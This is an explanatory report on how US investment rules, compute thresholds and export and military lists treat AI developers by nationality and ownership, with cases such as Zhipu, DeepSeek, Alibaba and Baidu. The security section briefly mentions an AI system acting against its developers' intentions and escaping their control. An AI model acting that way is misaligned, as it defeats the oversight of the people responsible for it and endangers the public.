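# National security treatment of AI developers by nationality and ownership

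## The question, and the tests used to call a developer foreign

Several governments regulate AI developers, the companies and institutes that train AI models, partly by where a developer comes from and who owns or backs it. The United States has many such rules, aimed mainly at China. A developer with Chinese links can lose access to American investors, chips, federal customers and app stores. No American developer faces these limits because of its origin, and officials often describe American developers' progress as a national asset.

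An American venture fund can invest in an AI company in San Francisco without notifying the Treasury Department. Before it invests in a company in Hangzhou, China, whose models perform equally well, it has to find out what the model is for and how much computation went into training it, because rules in force since January 2025 prohibit some of these investments and require a notice to Treasury for others. On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed replacing this graded system. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the new rule would prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system.

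*US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions* (Shalal, 2026) reports that Treasury gave as its reasons two years of rapid advances and doubts about the efficacy of "regulating or even distinguishing the most advanced models." If officials cannot reliably tell advanced models from ordinary ones, they can only sort by developer. There are exceptions for deals under $50,000 and for publicly traded companies, and investors could ask for exemptions in the national interest. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports the Chinese Foreign Ministry's reply that Washington should respect the principles of a market economy and stop interfering in normal business cooperation.

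People who argue about the Hangzhou and San Francisco companies often treat three questions as one. The first is a factual question about whether governments treat the companies differently, and the United States plainly does. The second is a legal question about which test a government uses to decide that a company is foreign or hostile. A company can be foreign by its address, by its shareholders or by who gives the orders. The third is a policy question about whether nationality should matter. Someone can believe that the Hangzhou company deserves stricter treatment and still think that counting its shareholders is a poor way to identify it.

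### Why capable AI counts as a security matter

Armies can use AI to pick targets, steer drones and plan operations. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help intruders as readily as defenders. A model with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry might help someone with little training make a weapon. Developers may also lose control of a system that acts against their intentions. The case against Chinese developers rests mostly on military use. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, argues in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that China's armed forces plan for "intelligentized warfare," in which AI coordinates precision strikes on an enemy's command systems, and that a policy called military-civil fusion would turn private inventions into weapons quickly. This is advocacy, but it matches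 the concerns Congress wrote into investment law about a rival state's military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. Those concerns do not include loss of control, and a system that escapes its developer would be dangerous wherever it was built.

### The five tests

US rules connect a company to a foreign government in five main ways, and most statutes combine two or more of them.

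The headquarters test is based on a company's address and the country under whose law it was organised. A startup registered in Shanghai meets it on its papers alone. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with the video app TikTok in mind, uses this test first. As printed in the U.S. Code, the Act treats a company as "controlled by a foreign adversary" if its domicile, headquarters or principal place of business is in an adversary country, or if it is organised under that country's law. The test's weakness is that companies can move. Manus, a Chinese AI startup, moved its legal home to Singapore, and Treasury then struggled to justify its review of an investment in Manus by the American venture firm Benchmark, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. Treasury's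 proposed rule would address this by treating the place where a company carries on its main activities as its principal place of business, wherever its formal headquarters is. This would also cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

An ownership test counts shares. Under the 2024 act, a combined stake of 20 percent is enough if the holders are people or companies from an adversary country. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of December 2025 (the COINS Act) sets the threshold at 50 percent in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for outbound investment. A company with 30 percent Chinese ownership therefore meets the 2024 act's threshold but not the COINS Act's. Neither threshold measures influence. A passive fund may hold a quarter of a company's shares and never vote, while a founder with a tenth of them can run the company if those shares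 carry extra votes. The investment rule now in force deals with part of this problem when the holder is a government. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Person of a country of concern*, 50 percent of the voting interest, the board's voting power or the equity is enough.

Control without ownership is the power to direct a company's decisions without a large shareholding. A Chinese firm that owns no shares in a developer would have this control if a contract let it appoint the chief executive. National security lawyers use a broader phrase, "foreign ownership, control or influence." *Foreign Control and the Corporate Form*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, explains this as a foreign entity's power to direct or influence an American company's management or operations. Such influence can be hard to prove, because a telephone call from an official to a founder with family in Hangzhou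 may leave no record, unlike a board seat or a contract. But a definition broad enough to cover that call also makes it hard for an honest company to know whether it counts as foreign-controlled. Treasury's proposal covers anyone from a listed country who can direct management "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise," and "or otherwise" could include many other means of control.

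The main American instrument for identifying ties to a military or intelligence service is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of the defence act that created it. Under Treasury's proposal, an investment that would otherwise need only a notice becomes illegal if the target is on the list. Such a list can miss a relationship that both sides keep secret. It can also become so broad that it gives officials no new information. FDD reads China's 2017 National Intelligence Law as requiring private firms under Chinese jurisdiction to cooperate with the authorities. If that duty counts as a tie, every company in Hangzhou has one, and the military test produces the same result as the headquarters test. A San Francisco company with a Pentagon contract also has military ties, so the test depends on which country's military is involved.

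The last test is the company's own conduct. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology, works largely this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) added 70 parties for "acting contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests" of the United States. Twenty-six of them were in Pakistan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so a conduct test can reach well beyond the states usually treated as hostile. But it can only be applied after a company has acted, so it is little help in judging a new developer with no record. It also depends on nationality more than it appears to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* describes 12 additions, 11 of them in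 China and one in Taiwan, for work that included developing advanced AI and supercomputers. American companies develop these too, so the objection is to who does the work and for whom.

### Ownership and control can point different ways

In everyday speech, people treat owning a company and controlling it as nearly the same thing. The 2024 act adds to the confusion because a 20 percent stake is enough to meet its definition of "controlled by a foreign adversary", even if the holders of that stake control nothing.

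A developer in Singapore could be 30 percent owned by investors registered in China who have no board seat and no special rights. Under the 2024 act's definition, an adversary controls this company. Under the COINS Act, it is not a "covered foreign person", because the stake is below 50 percent, unless someone from a listed country directs it in another way. If the investors sold down to 5 percent but signed a contract letting them choose the management, the company would fall below the ownership threshold in both statutes but meet the control test in both. The second arrangement would surely worry a security official more, yet a rule based only on shareholdings would allow it and block the first.

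A developer can also count as foreign because of who directs it. The COINS Act counts members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the political leaders of other listed countries as covered persons, so a company that takes direction from one of them is also covered. Rhodium reads the proposed rule as extending to companies whose management a citizen or permanent resident of China can direct. Under the current rule, a Chinese citizen who is also an American citizen or permanent resident does not count as a person of a country of concern, so two founders with the same birthplace and the same job can be treated differently because only one has a green card.

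Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a business outside China can also become a covered foreign person if it holds a board seat, shares or contractual power in a Chinese AI company and draws more than half its revenue from that company.

### What "foreign adversary" means

All these tests link a company to a government. American law separately defines which governments matter, and it has more than one list.

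Commerce's use of the label "foreign adversary" dates to a May 2019 executive order on the security of communications technology. Commerce published its first list in January 2021, naming China and five others (Fortnam, 2021, *Commerce names China a 'foreign adversary' in final ICT supply chain rule*). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of foreign adversaries* gives the standard as a "long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse" to American security or the safety of Americans. The August 7, 2026 version lists China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro." The Secretary of Commerce can add or remove names after consulting other agencies. Changes take effect on publication, without advance notice or public comment, and apply even to pending transactions. The list governs only the 2019 order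 and the rules made under it.

The 2024 TikTok act uses a shorter list, which it borrows from a statute on military purchasing. That statute, the U.S. Code's *Acquisition of sensitive materials from non-allied foreign nations*, restricts where the Pentagon may buy materials such as tungsten and tantalum, and its "covered nations" are North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. Because the statute itself names the four countries, changing the list requires Congress to pass a law and can't be done by a cabinet secretary.

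Other laws use the term "country of concern" instead of "foreign adversary," usually in connection with a particular thing a government might exploit, but the term does not denote a lower grade of hostility. The Justice Department's data rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of countries of concern*, repeats Commerce's standard of adverse conduct almost word for word and also requires a significant risk that the country will exploit Americans' sensitive data. The rule names six countries, which the Attorney General chooses with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Commerce. For outbound investment, President Biden's 2023 order named only China. The COINS Act raised the number to six, including Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros." Treasury left Venezuela out of its proposal because, as Shalal reports, it reasoned that Maduro's government "no longer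 exists" after US forces captured him in January 2026, though Commerce's list still named him seven months later.

These differences matter little for most AI developers, since China is on every list. They matter for developers in countries that are on only some of the lists. Cuba, for example, is a foreign adversary under Commerce's rules and a country of concern under the rules for American investors, but it is not on the TikTok act's list.

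### The legal tools

Once a company meets a test, the US government can act in several ways, most of which bind Americans. It has little legal power over what a company in Hangzhou trains, so it restricts the investors, suppliers, customers and app stores that the company wants to deal with.

| Tool | What it does to a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investment limits | Cuts off American capital, or requires investors to report their deals | Treasury's outbound investment rules |
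| Export controls | Requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology | The Entity List |
| Procurement bans | Stops federal agencies from buying or using its AI | The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025 |
| Forced sale | Bars app stores and hosting firms from carrying its app unless the foreign owner gives up control | The 2024 TikTok act |
| Supply chain exclusion | Lets an agency shut it out as a supplier because someone might sabotage or manipulate its product | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, an American developer |

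The tools differ a good deal in strength. Investment limits have so far produced modest paperwork, with about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The flat ban on AI investment is still a proposal. The law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* that comments close on December 7, 2026, that the COINS Act requires final rules by March 13, 2027, and that the graded system remains in force until then.

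Under the procurement bill, a federal council would publish and update a list of AI from the four adversary countries, according to the law firm Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Agencies could use a listed product only for purposes such as research, testing or counterterrorism, or where a critical mission required it.

A forced sale is the harshest of the five for a consumer business. The 2024 act names TikTok and its parent ByteDance, so no test applies to them. For any other company, the President must give public notice, report to Congress at least 30 days ahead and find a significant threat to national security. The owner then has 270 days to sell, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, an app store that still carries the app risks a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user it serves, or up to $5 billion for a million users. Selling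 the shares may not be enough, because the President must determine that the sale ends the adversary's control, according to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*.

Apart from ByteDance, TikTok and their affiliates, that power covers only services with more than a million monthly users on which people can see what other users have posted. Another company's chatbot would seem to fall outside it if each conversation is kept private, regardless of how capable the model is or who owns the company.

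## Computing thresholds for Chinese and American developers

For eighteen days in January 2025, two federal rules classified AI developers by the amount of computation used to train their models. A Treasury rule that took effect on January 2 restricted American investment in Chinese developers. A 2023 presidential order required developers in the United States to report their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it on January 20. Because both rules used the same measure, one can compare how they would have treated a developer in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco that had trained the same model.

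### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Like the distance on an odometer, it doesn't depend on speed. Engineers estimate it for a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often a word or part of one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total of about six operations per parameter per token is the 6 in the formula. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these models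 the formula counts only the "active" parameters.

A model with 400 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ operations to train, or 2.4 × 10²⁵. (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.) The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

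### The rule for American investors

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), known as Part 850, sets the investment thresholds. If a Chinese developer has trained a model with more than 10²³ operations, an American who invests in the company must notify Treasury. Above 10²⁵ operations, the investment is illegal. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the ban starts at 10²⁴.

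A model's purpose can also trigger the rule, whatever its size. Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer if its system is exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or if it intends the system for those uses. They must report an investment if the developer designed the system partly for such uses, or intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots. The rule does not cover a small Chinese company with a shopping chatbot trained using 10²² operations, so an American can invest in it without reporting the investment.

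The U.S. government does not approve these deals in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* contrasts the program with CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies case by case. Under Part 850, investors decide for themselves whether a deal is unrestricted, reportable or illegal. They have 30 days after closing to file a notice, and may receive only an acknowledgement in reply. But Treasury can hold them responsible for anything that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up, and it treats a startup's evasive answers as a warning sign. So a careful investor has to ask a startup how large its model is and how much data it was trained on in order to estimate the computing power used, a term the regulation does not define.

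The ban generally exempts publicly traded shares, as the 2026 proposal would, even when the company's models exceed 10²⁵ operations. Treasury is mainly concerned about what private investors provide besides money, such as managerial help and introductions to talented staff and other investors, which someone who buys a few listed shares does not provide.

### Who counts as Chinese

The restrictions apply to investment in a "covered foreign person." In the basic case, this is a "person of a country of concern," currently meaning a Chinese company, that engages in a listed activity, such as training a model above 10²³ operations. An American AI laboratory that trains such a model is not a covered foreign person, nor is a Chinese company that engages in none of the listed activities.

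Under the ownership test, one of two tests that use the 50 percent figure, a company counts as Chinese if Chinese holders, whether private or government, have at least half of its votes, board power or equity. Treasury adds private holders' stakes together even if the holders are unrelated, and it kept this approach after commenters asked it to apply the threshold to each holder separately. The test also applies through a chain of companies. If Chinese citizens own half of one company, and that company owns half of a developer in Singapore, the developer counts as Chinese even though the citizens' indirect share is only a quarter.

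The financial test covers an outside company with a stake or a say in a Chinese developer if such developers account for more than 50 percent of the company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. The spending measures matter because a young AI company may have no revenue. A Cayman Islands holding company that spends 60 percent of its operating budget through a laboratory in Hangzhou is covered even if the laboratory has never sold anything.

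The rule could block American investment in a startup even if the company is based in the United States. For example, a Chinese citizen without a green card might found a startup in San Francisco and keep half the shares. After one commenter worried that the rule would block American investment in such a startup, the U.S. Department of the Treasury confirmed that it could, because of the company's continuing tie to China through its owner. Treasury also refused to exempt Chinese citizens who hold a second passport from a third country, on the grounds that Chinese law might still compel them to disclose information.

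### What Congress changed, and what is still only a proposal

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the COINS Act, the investment part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, did not immediately change the rule. But the Act gave the program a firmer legal basis by putting it in statute. Part 850 had rested on a national emergency declared by President Biden, which a later president could have ended. The statute's provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

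The act extends the program beyond China and adds hypersonic systems and supercomputing to its list of sectors. It also changes who is covered. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) says the act leaves out the financial test and relies on direct or indirect 50 percent ownership, though the firm was unsure whether this would make any practical difference. The holding company in the Cayman Islands might escape coverage under the ownership test, unless someone in China can direct its management.

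Very little of this is in force yet. Treasury has published only its proposal, and American investors still have to use the 10²³ and 10²⁵ thresholds until it issues final rules.

The proposal would abolish both thresholds. That was more Treasury's decision than Congress's, since the act leaves the technical parameters to the Treasury Secretary, according to the department's announcement in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). The flat ban that would replace them applies to developers of any "super intelligence system." The phrase is misleading because superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Wiseman and Tang describe "superintelligence" as President Trump's favoured term for AI in general, and Rhodium Group reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots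 and drones.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury considered something close to this in 2024 and decided against it. It wrote that covering the whole AI sector would cost American investors and the economy significantly more, and that it wanted to avoid catching commercial and civilian systems with no security consequences. It expected the narrower rule to affect about 318 transactions a year, a deliberately high figure that it reached by tripling the average in a commercial database. It has received far fewer notices, roughly 100 in 21 months. The gap is hard to interpret because the estimate also included deals that the rule would ban, and because investors may have stayed away from China or some may have failed to report.

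### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry, to require companies to report to the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe the training, explain how they protected the finished model from theft and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

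The order did not forbid anyone from training, selling or investing in such a model. Its reporting duty applied regardless of nationality, but in practice it could reach only companies within American jurisdiction, so a developer in Hangzhou with no American business had nothing to report. The Commerce Department proposed a regular reporting schedule in September 2024 but never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California later used the same 10²⁶ figure in a 2025 state law.

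The new administration kept the investment rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration said in 2025 that it was reviewing whether the program had "sufficient controls to address national security threats." That same year, it ended compute reporting for American developers while looking for ways to tighten the limits on Chinese ones.

### One model, two developers

Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy a private stake in the developer of the model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. The developer is either a Chinese-owned company in Hangzhou or an American-owned one in San Francisco. Training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in both cases, and neither company works for an army or a spy agency.

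| Rule | Chinese developer | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Part 850, in force since January 2025 | The fund may not invest, because the model is above 10²⁵ | No effect |
| 2023 reporting order, revoked January 2025 | No effect on a company with no American business | No report due, because the model is below 10²⁶ |
| Treasury's October 2026 proposal | The fund may not invest, whatever the model's size | No effect |

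Training the same model takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations per trillion tokens. Investors in the Hangzhou company would have to notify Treasury once training had passed about 42 billion tokens, and could no longer invest after about 4.2 trillion. The San Francisco company could have trained on about 42 trillion tokens before it had to report to the government under the 2023 order, a thousand times the computation that triggers a notice in the Chinese case.

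The thousandfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference in treatment. Investors in Chinese developers had to file a notice describing the deal, whereas the 2023 order made American developers themselves hand over safety test results and details of their security, a more intrusive duty once it applied. The gap also disappears for biological models, where reporting started at 10²³ under both rules. Officials set a low threshold for American developers when they had a specific danger in mind, but they never used a compute threshold to cut an American developer off from investors.

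### Does compute measure danger?

Compute has advantages as a legal measure. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and an investor can check it without testing whether the model helps people build weapons. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. The U.S. Department of the Treasury considered other measures before choosing compute, partly for consistency with the 2023 order, and said it would watch for better ones.

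Treasury chose the 10²³ threshold by looking at how many publicly known Chinese models the rule would catch. That is a sensible way to estimate how many notices an office can expect, but it is little guide to what a model at that level can do, and the thresholds do not mark a point at which models become dangerous.

A developer can also build a capable model with relatively little computation. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose models alarmed American investors in January 2025, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the ban's 10²⁵ threshold. On compute alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek and filed a notice afterwards. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after two years a developer can match an older 10²⁵ model with 2.5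 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the ban's threshold.

Part 850 partly addresses this through a lower threshold for biological data and tests based on use, which can cover small models that are dangerous because of what they do. The rule also treats a substantial change to someone else's model as development, and Treasury gives removing a model's safeguards as an example. A Chinese company that stripped the safeguards from Llama 3.1 and sold the result would therefore seem to fall under the ban, even though Meta had done nearly all the computing.

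Treasury's doubts about telling advanced models from ordinary ones are a good reason to stop relying on compute, but they don't by themselves justify a ban on everything. Treasury could have tried to test what models can do, or kept the bans based on military and surveillance use. If compute is a poor guide to the danger of Chinese developers' models, it is an equally poor guide for American developers' models, so its failure does not show that nationality is a better one.

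### Capability, nationality or both

Whether the rule in force applies depends on the developer's nationality, and the model's size or purpose then determines whether the investor faces a ban, a notice requirement or neither. The fund could have invested freely if the Hangzhou company's model had used 10²² operations and had no sensitive purpose. It could also have invested, whatever the model's size, if the company had been American-owned and run from San Francisco. Part 850 has an exception for certain buyouts of Chinese owners, although a buyout does not change the model.

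Treasury combines a computing threshold with nationality because some governments can force companies to share technology with the armed forces. On this view, a capable model is a threat mainly where a hostile state can take it, and nationality roughly indicates where that is. The argument is coherent, but the rule covers every Chinese developer above the threshold, whether or not the state has ever approached that company. The 2026 proposal would go further, imposing the same ban on a Chinese company with a small shopping chatbot, which can now take American money without any paperwork, as on a company building one of the most capable models in the world.

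## Chinese developers on the US trade and military lists

Treasury's investment rules treat Chinese developers as a class, but two US lists name companies individually, so officials need a reason to list one company and not another. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers. The Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies mainly limits sales to the US government.

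### How a company gets onto the Entity List

Under the Export Administration Regulations, Commerce can list a foreign company if officials have reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They must base that belief on "specific and articulable facts", which is far less than proof, and they don't have to show the company those facts.

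A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by Treasury where appropriate, decides which companies to add to or remove from the list. It can add a company by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Three of the four regular members can therefore add a company, and any one member can block its removal.

A company usually learns of its listing from the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department change the list without advance notice or public comment. The same provision exempts these decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

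After a company is listed, suppliers often need a licence to send it anything subject to the export regulations, including ordinary software and laboratory equipment, and officials often review applications with a presumption of refusal. Americans can still use the company's models and buy its products.

A company on the list can ask the committee to remove it, but its home government's relations with Washington may matter more than its own arguments. In January 2025, Commerce removed several Indian entities while promoting nuclear cooperation with India. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Alan Estevez, then in charge of export controls, called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior" and described the removals as an incentive for working with the United States. Few Chinese companies can expect to be removed for that reason.

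### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Zhipu, a Beijing startup with roots in Tsinghua University, makes the GLM family of language models. The Commerce Department announced the listing of ten Zhipu companies on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it listed them because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

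The reason given for listing Zhipu doesn't mention a model, contract or military customer. Read literally, it could apply to almost any good AI laboratory in China that works with the state. Commerce was more specific about another company it listed at the same time. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, the department's press release linked that company to lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips, and said its work would let China make advanced chips for military use. The committee may have had equally specific evidence about Zhipu, but it published none, so outsiders can't assess it.

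Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees" with the decision to add it to the US entity list, according to Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity* (2025). Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* reports that the company also said it already had all the core technology it needed, so the listing would not significantly affect its business. *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, describes the listing as a consequence of the company's closeness to the Chinese government and forecasts damage to business confidence and foreign partnerships.

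Zhipu, which by then called itself Z.ai abroad, kept releasing models, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025. GLM-4.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. These events fit the company's prediction better than MLex's, though nobody knows what Zhipu would have built with free access to American suppliers. American controls on advanced chips also applied to Chinese buyers generally, so Zhipu had less to lose from a listing than a company in a country without those controls. The listing covers exports to Zhipu, so it didn't stop American programmers from downloading GLM-4.5.

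The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit research institute that opened in 2018 with support from the Chinese government. It was one of the 12 parties that Commerce listed in March 2025 over advanced AI and supercomputers. The academy protested, citing its non-profit status, and went on publishing. In June 2025 it released RoboBrain 2.0, an open-weight model for controlling robots. The academy gives its work away, so it has few sales to lose, and its scientists can still read American papers because American export rules do not cover published research. The listing probably does more harm by discouraging American universities and companies from working with the academy, but this effect is hard to measure.

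### DeepSeek's postponed listing

According to *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report in Malay Mail, the committee approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, together with the memory-chip maker CXMT and other Chinese companies. Unlike Zhipu, however, DeepSeek was still not on the list in June 2026, because Commerce had not published the decision. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the administration was holding back the listings of DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

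A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of training their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too.

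Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees the Entity List, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties, according to Reuters' sources. The Commerce Department had added no parties from any country since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap in more than a decade. The department replied that it used "many policy and enforcement tools" every day, and did not comment on DeepSeek.

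The backlog also included Chinese companies that supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland, one of the sources said. The delay may matter more for these companies, because an American supplier that has read about DeepSeek and can be careful with it may know nothing about an obscure maker of drone parts. If Commerce approves a listing but doesn't publish it, the supplier won't find the company on the list and can legally sell it anything that other rules allow.

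Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool." Stan (2026) wrote in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that officials had reached a conclusion, but it was not ratified for political reasons.

The administration has a reasonable defence. The law allows officials to consider foreign policy as well as national security, and China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American weapons makers need. If listing DeepSeek led Beijing to cut off those minerals, it could do more harm than letting the company keep buying ordinary American technology. On this view, officials traded one security interest for another, which is normal in diplomacy.

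The list may be a poor guide to danger, because Zhipu is on it and DeepSeek was not, and the difference may be little more than when officials were ready to publish. Waiting to list DeepSeek suggests that senior officials thought the country could tolerate the risk for months, which is hard to reconcile with calling DeepSeek an urgent threat. The delay does not show that the finding against DeepSeek was weak. All of this rests on unnamed sources, and the committee's evidence about DeepSeek is not public.

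Beijing objects to the list itself. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies. The Communist Party-owned newspaper also quotes experts who called the reported delay a positive signal for US-China relations.

Commerce was adding companies to the Entity List again by November 2026, but DeepSeek was not among the seven it named that month. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), all seven are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Commerce said there was a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing equipment to unauthorised users, but did not claim that any had done so. Six are affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American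 investigators had been looking into since 2024.

The seventh company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its reputation. So Commerce was willing to list a subsidiary of a leading Chinese developer, at least when the subsidiary was outside China and the charge concerned chips.

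The two governments were still bargaining over their lists. On November 9, 2026, the US Commerce Department extended its suspension of a rule that would apply Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates. The extension runs until January 10, 2027. The same day, China's commerce ministry gave some American companies on its "unreliable entity list" another two months' relief from a ban on trade and new investment. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that the ministry presented this as part of carrying out an agreement from the two sides' trade talks.

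### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The 1260H list is narrower, covering Chinese military companies that operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States. The Secretary of Defense must publish it every year until the end of 2030, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026).

A company can be placed on the US military list without making weapons. Judge Bradley Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, explains that one category is the "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base." This includes companies that knowingly receive Chinese government assistance through science and technology programmes started by China's military planning bodies. In 2024 Congress widened the category to include affiliates of the People's Liberation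 Army and of the agency that supervises state-owned companies. It also added companies that the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion," an award for manufacturers that lead the market in a particular product.

The Pentagon defends such a broad definition by pointing to military-civil fusion, which it says draws on companies, universities and research programmes "that appear to be civilian entities" (quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie). If so, a list of only arms manufacturers would miss much of the problem. But a state subsidy is weak evidence that a particular company helps the army. The Pentagon listed DJI, the drone maker that brought the case before Garcia, partly because China's economic planning agency had recognised it as a technology centre, one of 1,636 organisations with that status.

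Listing mainly restricts a company's business with the government. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security cannot contract with a listed company, and the Department of Energy cannot give it certain grants and loans. From 2027, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), Pentagon contractors also cannot supply certain products that include listed companies' goods or services. A private American business can still rent Alibaba's computers or use Baidu's chatbot, though its lawyers may advise against it, especially if the business hopes to sell to the Pentagon.

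The label affects companies differently. A lawyer for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, said in *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) that the listing had hurt the company's share price, frightened customers and put planned American manufacturing at risk. DJI's lawyer said the company had lost contracts and recruits. Yet DJI was still the market leader years after the Pentagon first listed it.

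### Alibaba, Baidu and the June 2026 additions

On June 8, 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to the list (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) and removed ten, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The additions included Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and Baidu, which develops the Ernie models, as well as the carmaker BYD, the robot maker Unitree and the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. In *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*, written for a newspaper that Alibaba owns, Frontado (2026) noted that the list had grown beyond defence, surveillance and state-owned groups to include some of China's best-known private companies.

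Companies on the list threatened legal action and Beijing called the list "discriminatory," according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026). Beijing retaliated two weeks later. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies that it described as linked to the US military. The ban also bars people in other countries from passing such goods from China on to those companies.

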